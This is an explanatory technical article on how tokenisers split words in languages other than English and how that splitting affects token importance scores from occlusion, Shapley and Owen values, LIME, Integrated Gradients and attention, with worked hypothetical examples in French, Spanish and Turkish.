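# Token importance scores in languages other than English: how to compute them and when to trust them

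## What an importance score is and how text becomes tokens

A token importance score is a number that represents how much one token in a text contributed to a language model's output. Tokens are the units that a program called a tokeniser cuts text into before the model processes it. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or part of a character. People compute importance scores to find out which parts of a text influenced an output, such as which words led a classifier to label a comment abusive. Researchers developed most of the methods on English, where a token is often a whole word. In many other languages, a typical word becomes several tokens, which makes it less clear what each score refers to.

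Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the French sentence *Personne ne veut aller à cette fête.* ("Nobody wants to go to this party.") as negative. A tokeniser might split the sentence into ten tokens, and an attribution method, which computes importance scores, might return the numbers below. The split and the numbers are hypothetical.

| Token | Person | ne | ne | veut | aller | à | cette | fê | te | . |
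|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The particle *ne* has the highest single score, so the negation may have mattered most. But the scores for the two halves of *Personne* add up to 0.32, which puts that word first if adding scores is valid. The pieces *fê* and *te* mean nothing on their own. The table also doesn't show whether the model relied on these tokens, or whether the English translation would have similar scores.

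Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, use this same sentence to show how unstable importance scores can be. They compare two sentiment classifiers, one built on XLM-R, which was trained on 100 languages, and the other on a French-only model. Both classifiers made the same prediction, but the same attribution method produced substantially different scores for each. They interpret this as a sign that the two models reach the prediction through different internal processes. That may be right, but the models also have different tokenisers, and the scores may not accurately reflect how one or both models work.

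### How a tokeniser learns its vocabulary

A tokeniser works from a fixed vocabulary, which its developers build before they train the model. They usually use byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size they want.

A toy corpus shows the steps. It has eleven English words: *hand* five times, *land* four times and *an* twice. It also has three Finnish words: *talo* ("house") twice and *talossa* ("in the house") once.

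| Merge | Pair joined | Count | *hand* | *land* | *talossa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | h a n d | l a n d | t a l o s s a |
| 1 | a + n | 11 | h an d | l an d | t a l o s s a |
| 2 | an + d | 9 | h and | l and | t a l o s s a |
| 3 | h + and | 5 | hand | l and | t a l o s s a |
| 4 | l + and | 4 | hand | land | t a l o s s a |
| 5–7 | t, a, l, o | 3 each | hand | land | talo s s a |

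If the developers stop after four merges, every English word in the corpus is one token and *talossa* is seven. Three more merges join the stem into one token, but the case ending *-ssa*, which means "in", stays in single letters because it occurred only once. To tokenise new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The unseen English word *sand* becomes the two tokens *s* and *and*.

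WordPiece, which the early language model BERT uses, also joins pairs, but it chooses pairs whose parts occur together often relative to how often each part occurs overall. SentencePiece, a software package, treats the space as another symbol, so it can learn from languages that don't put spaces between words. Byte-level schemes start from the 256 possible bytes, so no character is ever unknown, but they can split characters from scripts that were rare in the training text into several tokens. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Korean syllable block or a Japanese character three. If no merge has joined those three bytes, the character becomes three tokens, and an attribution method scores each one separately.

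Languages with little training text therefore get fewer merges, so their words are split into more tokens. *The Token Tax* (2025) gives this explanation. Word structure matters too, because a language that packs case, number and person into endings has more distinct word forms, each of them rarer. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, a single-author preprint by Ovcharov (2026), helps somewhat to separate the two causes. On translations of the same sentences, Ukrainian averages 2.66 tokens per word, against 2.25 for Polish and 2.28 for Czech, though the three languages have similarly complex grammar. Script alone doesn't explain the gap, since Bulgarian, also written in Cyrillic, averages 2.33. Ovcharov attributes the gap to Ukrainian's under-representation in the training text. The figures are consistent with this, though Ukrainian averages only 9 per cent more tokens per word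 than Slovak (2.45).

The tokeniser matters at least as much as the language. Ovcharov shows how six tokenisers split the Ukrainian word for "responsibility", *відповідальність*. In Latin letters, Meta's Llama 3.3 produces *vid-povid-al-nist*, four pieces that follow the word's structure. DeepSeek V3, with a vocabulary of about the same size, produces eight pieces, and Alibaba's Qwen3 produces nine, *v-i-d-pov-i-d-aln-i-st*. Ovcharov concludes that tokenisers that produce few tokens cut words at the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word. The example supports this only loosely, because Google's Gemma 2 also produces just four pieces, *vid-povi-dal-nist*, but splits the root *povid*.

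### Counting the pieces

Fertility is the average number of tokens that a tokeniser makes from one word. For a text of *n* words *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, with |T(*w*ᵢ)| for the number of tokens in word *i*:

fertility = (|T(*w*₁)| + … + |T(*w*ₙ)|) / *n*

The splitting ratio is the share of words that become two or more tokens. *FineWeb2* (2025) calls this the proportion of continued words. Without the full stop, the seven words in the French example make nine tokens, so the fertility is 9/7, or about 1.29. Two of the words, *Personne* and *fête*, are split, so the splitting ratio is 2/7, or about 0.29. A tool that splits text into words at spaces would count the full stop as part of *fête.* and report a fertility of 10/7, or about 1.43. With short texts, it is worth checking which convention a tool follows.

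Two texts can have the same fertility but different splitting ratios, so it helps to have both measures. Suppose one text has two words of three tokens each, and another has a one-token word and a five-token word. Both have a fertility of 3, but the splitting ratio is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) argues more generally that the average hides heavily fragmented words.

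The most useful recent figures come from *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026), which ran 24 tokenisers released between 2019 and 2025 on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. The table shows two of these tokenisers. Chiu reports the share of words that stay whole, so the splitting ratio is one minus that share.

| Language (script) | Gemma 2: fertility | Gemma 2: words split | Qwen3: fertility | Qwen3: words split |
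|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 1.4 | 27% | 1.6 | 36% |
| French (Latin) | 1.8 | 45% | 2.1 | 57% |
| Turkish (Latin) | 2.6 | 82% | 3.0 | 86% |
| Russian (Cyrillic) | 2.5 | 76% | 3.1 | 80% |
| Arabic (Arabic) | 2.5 | 80% | 2.6 | 78% |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 2.5 | 72% | 4.5 | 96% |
| Korean (Hangul) | 3.1 | 91% | 3.1 | 92% |

Even a fairly recent tokeniser splits most words in five of these seven languages. The tokeniser of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, splits words much more, making 7.2 tokens per Russian word and 8.3 per Hindi word on the same articles. Within Europe, Ovcharov's averages over six tokenisers run from 1.23 tokens per word for English and 1.76 for German to 2.99 for Finnish and 3.09 for Greek. The Greek values range from 2.29 to 5.73, depending on the tokeniser. Ovcharov's English value is lower than either of Chiu's, perhaps partly because they used different kinds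 of text. In Ukrainian, Ovcharov found that encyclopedia articles take more tokens per word than news with every tokeniser he tried on both, although the ranking of the tokenisers stayed the same.

Counting tokens per word can mislead when comparing languages. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a program that looks for spaces counts a whole phrase or sentence as one word. Chiu's figure of 37 tokens per Japanese "word" for Gemma 2 therefore means little, as does the finding that GPT-2 makes 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English. Per character, the ratio is 8.8. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, counts characters for these scripts and gets 0.37 tokens per Thai character for Gemma 3, an average of nearly three characters per token. This per-character figure cannot be compared with the 1.3 tokens per English word that Gubler reports for OpenAI's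 gpt-oss, and Gubler advises comparing tokenisers only within one language.

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, is also hard to compare between languages that put spaces between words. Even on parallel text, it can differ because the number of words differs, so Ovcharov goes too far in arguing that any difference must come from the tokeniser. If Finnish *talossa* and its English equivalent "in the house" are each split into three tokens, their fertilities are 3 and 1, although the model processes the same number of tokens. For importance scores, tokens per word is still the number to look at, because it determines how many scores a typical word gets.

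High fertility also tends to come with other disadvantages. *The Token Tax* found that accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 of its regressions (ten models, five subjects), though the link was statistically significant in only 24. It also cautions that fertility is partly a proxy for the amount of training data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which studies how a model's internal representation of its assistant role varies with language, tried to separate the two. A language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, still predicted the results after adjusting for fertility. For one of the study's two measures, fertility had no significant effect after accounting for that share. So when importance scores look bad in a language with many tokens per word, splitting is one possible cause, and the model's weaker grasp of the language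 is another.

### How the scores are computed

Here, *f*(*x*) is the model output being explained, usually the probability of the predicted class or of the next token. Each token *i* enters the model as a list of numbers called its embedding, *e*ᵢ.

The method that needs the least computation uses attention, the weights with which a model mixes information from different positions. Zhao and Aletras score each token by the attention weight it receives in the last layer from the special position on which the classifier bases its answer. This requires running the model only once. Researchers have long disputed whether these weights explain anything, since a token can receive a large weight and still change the answer very little.

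Gradient times input asks how fast the output would change if the embedding changed slightly, and multiplies that slope by the embedding itself:

score(*i*) = *e*ᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*e*ᵢ

A slope is a local fact, which is the weakness here. When the model is already almost certain, the output barely moves in response to small changes, and even a decisive token may score close to zero. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the slope along a straight path from an empty baseline *b*, often a row of zeros, to the real input:

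score(*i*) = (*e*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *t*(*e* − *b*))/∂*e*ᵢ d*t*

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over tens of steps, so the scores add up to approximately *f*(*e*) − *f*(*b*), the difference between the outputs for the sentence and the baseline. The user chooses the baseline, and this choice affects every score.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. It deletes or masks a token and records the drop:

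score(*i*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*)

Deleting one token at a time fails when two tokens carry the same information. Suppose that *Personne* and *ne* were each one token and each enough to signal the negation, so that the probability of "negative" is 0.9 with either or both and 0.5 with neither. Deleting either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both score zero.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, repair this. They average the effect of adding token *i* to every possible subset *S* of the other tokens:

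score(*i*) = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

In the example, adding *Personne* to nothing raises the probability by 0.4 and adding it to *ne* raises it by 0, so its Shapley value is 0.2, and *ne* gets 0.2 as well. LIME, a related method, deletes random sets of tokens many times and fits a linear formula to the results:

*f* ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

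Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if token *i* is present and 0 if not. Versions closer to the original text count more in the fit, and the weight *w*ᵢ becomes the token's score.

Methods that delete tokens need more model runs when a tokeniser splits text into more tokens. Occlusion takes one run per token plus one for the full text. Exact Shapley values take 2ⁿ runs for n tokens, so a sentence of ten tokens takes 1,024 runs, and the same sentence split into twenty takes over a million. Practical tools such as SHAP therefore only estimate these values from a sample. Speakers of languages other than English often pay more for ordinary use too. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play dialogue games in 30 languages and found that the median non-English language cost 31 per cent more to run than English.

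A deletion method that treats *fê* and *te* as separate items tests the model on sentences that contain half a word, which no writer would produce. The way a word is split can therefore affect the scores as well as the cost of computing them.

### Faithful scores and plausible scores

Since the methods disagree, users need a standard for judging them, and there are two. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model relied on. Plausibility is how well they agree with what people consider important.

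Suppose the classifier in the French example learned from reviews by the neighbours of a noisy venue. Nearly every training text with the word *fête* was a complaint, so the model treats the word itself as negative. It would give the same label to *Tout le monde veut aller à cette fête* ("Everybody wants to go to this party"). Scores that concentrate on *fête* are therefore faithful, though a French reader would find them odd. Someone who wants to catch the flaw needs these scores, because more plausible ones that concentrate on *Personne ne* would misdescribe the model and wrongly reassure them.

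Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because people can mark the words they think matter. Researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, since nobody can mark what a model relied on. They mostly use removal tests, which take out the top-scoring tokens (the rationale) and check whether the prediction changes. These tests have their own problems in languages where the tokenizer splits words into many pieces.

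### Which languages the research covers

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025) reviewed 226 papers for their EMNLP survey, *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, using a search that ended in February 2025. They count a language as low-resource if it makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl. Such languages appear in only 8 per cent of the papers. Among studies of higher-resource languages, 30 per cent involve Chinese, 16 per cent German and 10 per cent French. The search used the names of languages with over a million speakers, so it may have missed some work on smaller languages, though hardly enough to change the overall pattern.

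Much of the work on low-resource languages applies LIME or SHAP without adapting it, to tasks such as hate speech detection in Roman Urdu or Sindhi. Resck and colleagues also note that the metrics for judging explanations were often not designed for multilingual models. So researchers have generally done the least to check whether the scores mean anything in the languages whose words a tokeniser is most likely to break apart.

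## How splitting words into tokens changes the scores

Zhao and Aletras report that Spanish BERT, a model trained only on Spanish, keeps the word *desagradable* ("unpleasant") whole, while multilingual BERT splits it into *desa*, *grada* and *ble*. Multilingual BERT also splits *defectos* ("defects") into *def*, *ecto* and *s*. An attribution method therefore returns one score for *desagradable* with Spanish BERT and three with multilingual BERT. The obvious way to get a single score from the three is to add them (the next section compares this with other rules), but the total may not equal the score the word would have received as a single token.

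To isolate the effect of splitting, the examples below compare hypothetical models that respond identically to any text made of whole words. The models differ only in whether a word is one token or several, and in how they respond when part of a word is missing. All scores and probabilities in the examples are invented.

### Deleting part of a word

Suppose a classifier gives *El hotel es desagradable* ("The hotel is unpleasant") a 0.90 probability of being negative, and 0.50 without the last word. Occlusion then gives *desagradable* a score of 0.40.

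If *desagradable* ("unpleasant") is split into *desa*, *grada* and *ble*, occlusion deletes one piece at a time, never the whole word, and the result depends on how the model handles what remains. Without *ble*, the remainder is *desagrada*, a Spanish verb form meaning "displeases", so the prediction may hardly change. Without *grada*, it is *desable*, which isn't a word. Without *desa*, the other two pieces attach to the previous word, because multilingual BERT marks them as continuations, and the text becomes *El hotel esgradable*.

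| Deleted part | Score if the model still recognises the damaged word | Score if the model needs the whole word |
|---|---|---|
| *desagradable* | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| *desa* | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| *grada* | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| *ble* | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Sum of the three pieces | 0.18 | 1.16 |

In the middle column, the pieces' scores add up to less than half of the word's score because any two pieces carry most of the information. In the right-hand column, they add up to almost three times the word's score.

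The ranking changes too. Suppose the sentence continues with *y caro* ("and expensive"), and *caro* is a single token with a score of 0.15. In the middle column, *caro* outranks every piece of *desagradable*, although the whole word scores far higher. In the right-hand column, all three pieces outrank *caro*, so a three-token rationale would contain only *desagradable*.

When Zhao and Aletras read through the rationales, they noticed that those of multilingual models more often contained pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and articles, while those of monolingual models more often contained nouns and adjectives. They suspect this is because monolingual models are more specialised in their language. Splitting could also explain the difference, because function words are short and common and usually stay whole, while a noun such as *defectos* may have its score divided among three pieces.

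A piece can also score more than its word for a linguistic reason. If a tokeniser split the word at its morpheme boundary, into *des* and *agradable*, deleting *des* would leave the Spanish for "pleasant". The probability of "negative" might then fall to 0.05, giving *des* a score of 0.85, more than twice the score of the whole word. That score is correct, but it measures the effect of changing "unpleasant" to "pleasant", while the word's score of 0.40 measures the effect of removing the adjective. Adding the scores of *des* and *agradable* therefore gives a total with no clear meaning.

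English has such cases too. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a tokeniser that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending", the second of which is itself a word. The paper also warns that changing single tokens can produce text unlike the model's usual input. For example, replacing the token "Palm" in the name of a Florida city gives the name of a place that probably doesn't exist. Captum, a software library of attribution methods, therefore lets users choose which units to remove, such as words, phrases or whole sentences.

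Replacing pieces with a mask symbol avoids non-words like *esgradable*, but a smaller version of the problem remains. Three masks in a row, unlike a single mask, indicate that a long word stood there, so even the score for removing the whole word can depend on how many tokens it had.

### Shapley values for a split word

Shapley values work better than occlusion when several words carry the same information, but they still depend on how words are split into tokens.

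Suppose a text has two words, A and B, and the model outputs 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 if neither is. Like *Personne* and *ne* in the French example, the two words share the credit equally, so each is worth 1/2. Adding the tokens one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each token adds gives the same values.

If we split A into two tokens, A₁ and A₂, there are six possible orders. The table shows which token raises the output to 1 in each order.

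| Order of adding | If the model needs both halves of A | If either half of A is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, B | A₂ | A₁ |
| A₂, A₁, B | A₁ | A₂ |
| A₁, B, A₂ | B | A₁ |
| A₂, B, A₁ | B | A₂ |
| B, A₁, A₂ | B | B |
| B, A₂, A₁ | B | B |
| Total for A | 2/6 = 1/3 | 4/6 = 2/3 |
| Total for B | 4/6 = 2/3 | 2/6 = 1/3 |

Splitting A into two pieces lowers its total from 1/2 to 1/3 if the model needs both pieces and raises it to 2/3 if either one is enough, although the model treats the words A and B exactly as before. With *k* pieces, these totals become 1/(*k* + 1) and *k*/(*k* + 1). For a word in three pieces, like *desagradable*, they are 1/4 and 3/4.

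If B also splits, into *m* pieces that behave like A's, then A's total is *m*/(*k* + *m*) when every piece of a word is necessary and *k*/(*k* + *m*) when one piece is enough. Both equal 1/2 when the words have the same number of pieces. So in this example the distortion comes from uneven splitting within a sentence, not from high fertility itself. Uneven splitting is hard to avoid because names, rare words and long inflected forms get more pieces than common short words.

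Most real words probably lie between the two cases. Splitting is harmless if the model relies on a single piece, such as the root, and ignores the others, because that piece gets the full 1/2 and the rest get 0. It is also harmless if the output is a sum of separate contributions from each word, because a word's pieces then always add up to its contribution. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) adds up token scores to get scores for whole sentences, and notes that this step assumes the features are independent. Sentiment classifiers often break that assumption because they are already certain after one negative word.

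### Owen values keep the pieces of a word together

The Owen value is a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it as a two-step procedure that first divides the total among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. Here, each word is a group and its tokens are the members.

The Owen value counts only the orders in which the pieces of a word stand next to each other, which removes the third and fourth rows of the table above. In both columns, a piece of A raises the output to 1 in two of the remaining four orders, and B does in the other two. A's total is therefore 2/4 = 1/2, the same as before the split.

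For a text of *m* words, and a token *i* in a word of *k* tokens, the formula is:

score(*i*) = Σ over *R* Σ over *S* of [ |*R*|! (*m* − |*R*| − 1)! / *m*! ] × [ |*S*|! (*k* − |*S*| − 1)! / *k*! ] × [*f*(*R*, *S* and *i*) − *f*(*R* and *S*)]

*R* runs over every set of the other words, each complete, and *S* over every set of the other tokens in the same word, so the formula never combines part of one word with part of another. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, state a property that goes back to work from 1992: the Owen values of a group's members add up to the Shapley value the group would have as a single player. This holds for any function *f*, which explains the return to 1/2 in the small example.

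Someone who only wants word scores therefore doesn't need to run the model on parts of words. They can hide and show whole words and compute ordinary Shapley values. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) does this for a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It estimates one score per word, so there are no token scores to combine afterwards. It uses 25 samples and replaces absent words with the embedding of the padding symbol. Owen values also divide each word's score among its tokens. That division still depends on how the model responds to fragments, so it deserves less trust than the word's total.

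PartitionExplainer, a tool in the widely used SHAP library, takes a similar approach. According to SHAP's documentation, it scores tokens using a hierarchy of groups, returns Owen values, and gives each group the credit it would have had as one unit. With a balanced hierarchy, the number of steps needed for exact scores grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of exponentially. A contributor on GitHub objects that the results are, strictly speaking, Winter values, which extend Owen values to groups within groups.

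If any one of three words, A, B and C, is enough for the prediction, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. But if the hierarchy first joins A with B and then joins that pair with C, C gets 1/2 and A and B get 1/4 each. When a hierarchy joins the pieces of each word before anything else, the tokeniser's splits don't affect the words' totals, but the totals do depend on which words the hierarchy joins next. A user can avoid this by passing SHAP's text masker a tokeniser that splits only between words. The masker hides whatever units the tokeniser produces, so the scores are then for whole words.

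### Sampled scores and LIME

Splitting words into more tokens multiplies the possible combinations of tokens, and for longer texts programs can only sample these combinations. *The Query Channel* (2026), a theoretical study of explanations based on masking, argues that with a fixed number of model runs, very fine splitting may make it impossible to recover faithful scores with TokenSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values for tokens. This is a plausible argument by analogy with image resolution, but not a measurement.

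Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP several times on each English text in their study and compared the top-ranked items. The rankings agreed more from run to run when the units were sentences than when they were tokens. Grouping tokens into words should improve agreement less, because words are much smaller than sentences, but it should help most where words are split into many tokens.

LIME can also give a word a lower total score when it is split into more tokens, even if no other word matters. Suppose the output is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and that each token has a 1/2 chance of surviving LIME's random deletions. (This ignores the extra weight LIME gives to versions close to the original.) As a single token, the word gets a weight of 1. If it is split into three tokens and all three are needed, each token makes a difference only when the other two survive, which happens a quarter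 of the time. Each therefore gets a weight of 1/4, and the three add up to 3/4. The total is also 3/4 if any one token is enough, because each then matters only when the other two are missing. With four tokens, the total is 1/2 in either case. Shapley values would add up to 1 in all of these cases.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Summing the scores of a word's tokens therefore gives the part of that difference that comes from changing the word's embeddings as the whole text moves from the baseline to the real input.

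But completeness fixes only the grand total. The earlier example works here as well if a single number stands for each token, 0 at the baseline and 1 in the real text. A function that reaches 1 when either word is present is:

*f* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The slope with respect to *a* is 1 − *b*. Along the path both numbers equal *t*, so A's score is ∫₀¹ (1 − *t*) d*t* = 1/2.

If the model needs both halves of A, then *a* = *a*₁*a*₂. The slope with respect to *a*₁ is *a*₂(1 − *b*), or *t*(1 − *t*) along the path, which integrates to 1/6, so the two halves together get 1/3. If either half is enough, then *a* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂), the slope along the path is (1 − *t*)², and each half gets 1/3, for a total of 2/3. Both totals equal the Shapley totals. The two methods always agree for functions built from products in this way, so Integrated Gradients is equally sensitive to uneven splitting.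 Adding up the scores of a word's pieces is legitimate, but the total may differ from the score the word would have had as one token.

The baseline is a second source of variation. It needs one entry per token, whether the entries are zeros or, as in an example from Zafar and colleagues, the token for unknown words, so splitting a word makes the baseline longer. *El hotel es desagradable* has four tokens in one model and six in the other if its first three words are single tokens. Suppose both models give the real text 0.90, but the first gives 0.50 for four padding symbols and the second gives 0.62 for six. The scores add up to the difference between each model's two outputs, which is 0.40 in the first model and 0.28 in the second. The words therefore look less important on average in the second model only because its baseline output is higher.

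Reporting the baseline output next to the scores makes this visible. Dividing each score by the total puts the two models on the same scale, but the results become unstable when the total is close to zero.

### Attention and gradient norms

Attention weights are never negative, and the weights from one position add up to 1 over all tokens. If the classifier spread its attention evenly over *El hotel es desagradable*, with one token per word, each word would get 1/4. If *desagradable* were split into three pieces, there would be six tokens with a weight of 1/6 each, and the word's total would be 3/6 = 1/2. Its weight would double just because it has more pieces. Trained models don't spread their attention evenly, and they may learn to put less weight on continuation pieces, so the increase can be smaller or disappear, but nothing in the method prevents it.

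A gradient norm is the size of the slope for a token, without its sign. Suppose one piece of a word pushes the output up by 0.3 and another pushes it down by 0.3. Signed scores add up to 0, which is reasonable if the two effects cancel. Unsigned ones add up to 0.6. In general, the sizes of two slopes *g*₁ and *g*₂ add up to at least the size of their sum:

‖*g*₁‖ + ‖*g*₂‖ ≥ ‖*g*₁ + *g*₂‖

Splitting a word can therefore raise its total score. This can also happen with Integrated Gradients if a program takes the norm of each token's result instead of summing its coordinates, because completeness no longer applies.

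In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) computed the importance of each word for a model's next-word predictions and used these scores to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. For each method, including Integrated Gradients, they reduced each token's result to a norm and then added up the norms for the tokens in a word. They added up attention weights across tokens too. In English this probably matters little, since most words are single tokens. In Turkish or Hindi the scores would partly measure the number of tokens in each word, and a similar study would need to control for that. Rahimi and colleagues already control for the sound of the recording and the rate of words, but these only overlap with word length.

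Even when token scores add up exactly to the model's output, they can favour words that are split into several tokens. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's raw score for a target token (its logit) into one part per input token, and the parts add up exactly to the logit. To do this, it shares out each neuron's output among the tokens in proportion to e raised to the power of each token's relevance to that neuron. A token with zero relevance therefore still has a weight of e⁰ = 1. If the input is two single-token words and both have zero relevance to a neuron, each word gets half of the neuron's output. If one of the words is split into two tokens that also have zero relevance, that word gets two thirds.

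This calculation covers a single neuron, and the effect on the final scores could be small if a few relevant tokens dominate most neurons. Hong and colleagues also discuss other ways of sharing. Still, the calculation is a reason to check whether a method's additivity keeps its scores from changing with the tokeniser, rather than assume that it does.

### When the model's output is a split word

So far the output was a class. When a model writes text, the word to explain may itself consist of several tokens, and the model produces them one after another. The chain rule gives the probability of such a word. For tokens *y*₁ and *y*₂ after a prompt *x*:

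P(*y*₁*y*₂ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. Occlusion, Shapley values, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are linear in the output they explain, so a user can compute scores for the log-probability of each output token and add them. *TokenShapley* (2025), which traces a model's response back to tokens in its context, uses this linearity to add Shapley values over all the tokens of the response.

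The sum explains the word's log-probability only if the individual scores explain log-probabilities. If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, adding scores for the plain probabilities explains 1.70, which is not a probability. Sums of unsigned norms don't explain the word's log-probability either. When the model predicts *y*₂, *y*₁ is already part of the input, so a removal method should leave *y*₁ in place. Otherwise, much of the credit may go to *y*₁.

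Scoring only the first token of the word is simpler, and Rahimi and colleagues do this when the next word in the story is split. This is often good enough in English, but it can fail badly in a language where related words share a beginning and differ in their endings.

Turkish *olumlu* means "positive" and *olumsuz* means "negative". Suppose a tokeniser cuts them into *olum* + *lu* and *olum* + *suz*, though a real one may keep either word whole. The prompt is *Film sıkıcıydı. Yorumun duygusu:* ("The film was boring. Sentiment of the comment:"), and the model answers *olumsuz*.

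| Prompt | Probability of *olum* | Probability of *suz* after *olum* | Probability of *lu* after *olum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Without *sıkıcıydı* ("was boring") | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Without *duygusu* ("sentiment") | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The first token shows only that the model is about to give a sentiment. The word *sıkıcıydı* decides which sentiment, but it has no effect on the first token and so gets a score of zero. These are the occlusion scores in natural logarithms:

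| Deleted word | First token only | Whole word *olumsuz* | *olumsuz* against *olumlu* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sıkıcıydı* | 0 | 0.69 | 1.99 |
| *duygusu* | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

Scoring the whole word corrects the zero, but it still ranks *duygusu* first. That is a correct answer to the question of why the model wrote *olumsuz* rather than anything else at all. Most users want to know why it chose "negative" over "positive". Contrastive scores, in the last column, answer this by explaining the difference between two log-probabilities:

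*f*(*x*) = log P(*olumsuz* | *x*) − log P(*olumlu* | *x*)

Both words begin with *olum*, so its probability cancels out, and the difference between their log probabilities depends only on the probabilities of *suz* and *lu*. Deleting *sıkıcıydı* changes this difference from log(0.80/0.15) = 1.67 to log(0.40/0.55) = −0.32, a drop of 1.99. Deleting *duygusu* leaves the difference unchanged.

The scores depend on which alternative the user chooses. Comparing *olumsuz* with a word for "neutral" could give a different ranking. The product of the probabilities of *olum* and *suz* also includes texts that continue to *olumsuzluk* ("negativity"). Multiplying by the probability that the next token doesn't continue the word excludes these texts.

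Printing the tokens of each possible answer as they would appear after the prompt is a useful first step. If the answers differ in their first token, comparing those tokens is usually enough. Users can also ask the model for a letter or number instead of a word. This avoids splitting the answer, but it changes the prompt, so the scores explain a different prediction.

### Cutting the same text differently

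A vocabulary usually allows many ways to write the same text. If it contains the pieces *des*, *agra*, *da* and *ble*, they spell *desagradable* just as well as the tokeniser's own three pieces do. This makes it possible to test word scores directly:

1. Compute the scores with the tokeniser's usual cut and add them up for each word. For a sampling method, do this several times to see how much the totals vary by chance.
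2. Cut one word differently, leave the rest alone, and check that the new tokens spell exactly the same text. Give the model the tokens themselves, since passing it text would restore the usual cut.
3. Compare the model's output with the original output, and set the cut aside if the output has clearly moved.
4. Compute the word totals again and see how far they and their ranking have changed.

If *desagradable* has total scores of 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41 when split into tokens in three different ways, the tokeniser has little influence on the result. If the totals are 0.40, 0.22 and 0.61 while the prediction stays the same, they depend as much on the split as on the word.

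The third step matters because a model may respond differently to an unusual cut. Earlier work found that models perform almost as well on English text cut in unusual ways. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested whether this holds in other languages. They used six sets of questions in up to 27 languages, covering subjects such as mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. For each question, they chose a cut of the entire text at random, with every possible cut equally likely. Accuracy fell by an average of 24 per cent for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), 11 per cent for Qwen3 (8 billion) and 10 per cent for Gemma 3 (12 billion), relative to the usual cut. When they cut the text into single characters, accuracy fell by 41, 16 and 21 per cent.

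Random splits mostly produce more tokens than the usual split, so Ghosh and Jyothi also tested random splits with almost the same number of tokens. With up to 5 per cent more tokens than usual, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell in 23 of 24 languages. English lost 0.1 points, Chinese 0.2, German 1.5, Basque 4.5 and Hungarian 7.8, while French gained 0.4. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that where the splits fall matters apart from the number of tokens, which seems right. They also conclude that the accuracy gap largely persists, but that is too strong. The average loss was about 3 points, whereas each of the three models lost at least 6 on the same questions when the number of tokens was unrestricted. Splits with nearly the usual number of tokens probably also leave most words split as usual, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of token count from the effect of position.

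Ghosh and Jyothi also report that languages whose words are split into more tokens are more sensitive. Their regressions support this less clearly, at least in the four languages for which they list coefficients. Within English and Chinese, questions with more tokens per word were noticeably more likely to go wrong under a random cut, but the coefficients for Basque and Italian are close to zero. They acknowledge that they can't tell which factor causes the differences, since vocabulary, training data and language vary together.

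The study measured accuracy, not importance scores, so it doesn't show how much word scores move. It does show that the prediction will stay the same, as the check requires, more often in English than in Hungarian. Small changes to one word at a time are therefore safer than splitting the whole text differently. Larger models help a little. On translated mathematics problems, the relative loss in accuracy fell from 21 per cent for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters to 16 per cent with 14 billion.

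Fine-tuning helps less than it first appears. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3 on English questions split into tokens in many different ways, and its accuracy on randomly split text rose from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent. But its accuracy on normally split text rose by a similar amount, from 78.3 to 81.8 per cent, so random splitting still caused a relative loss in accuracy of about 9 per cent.

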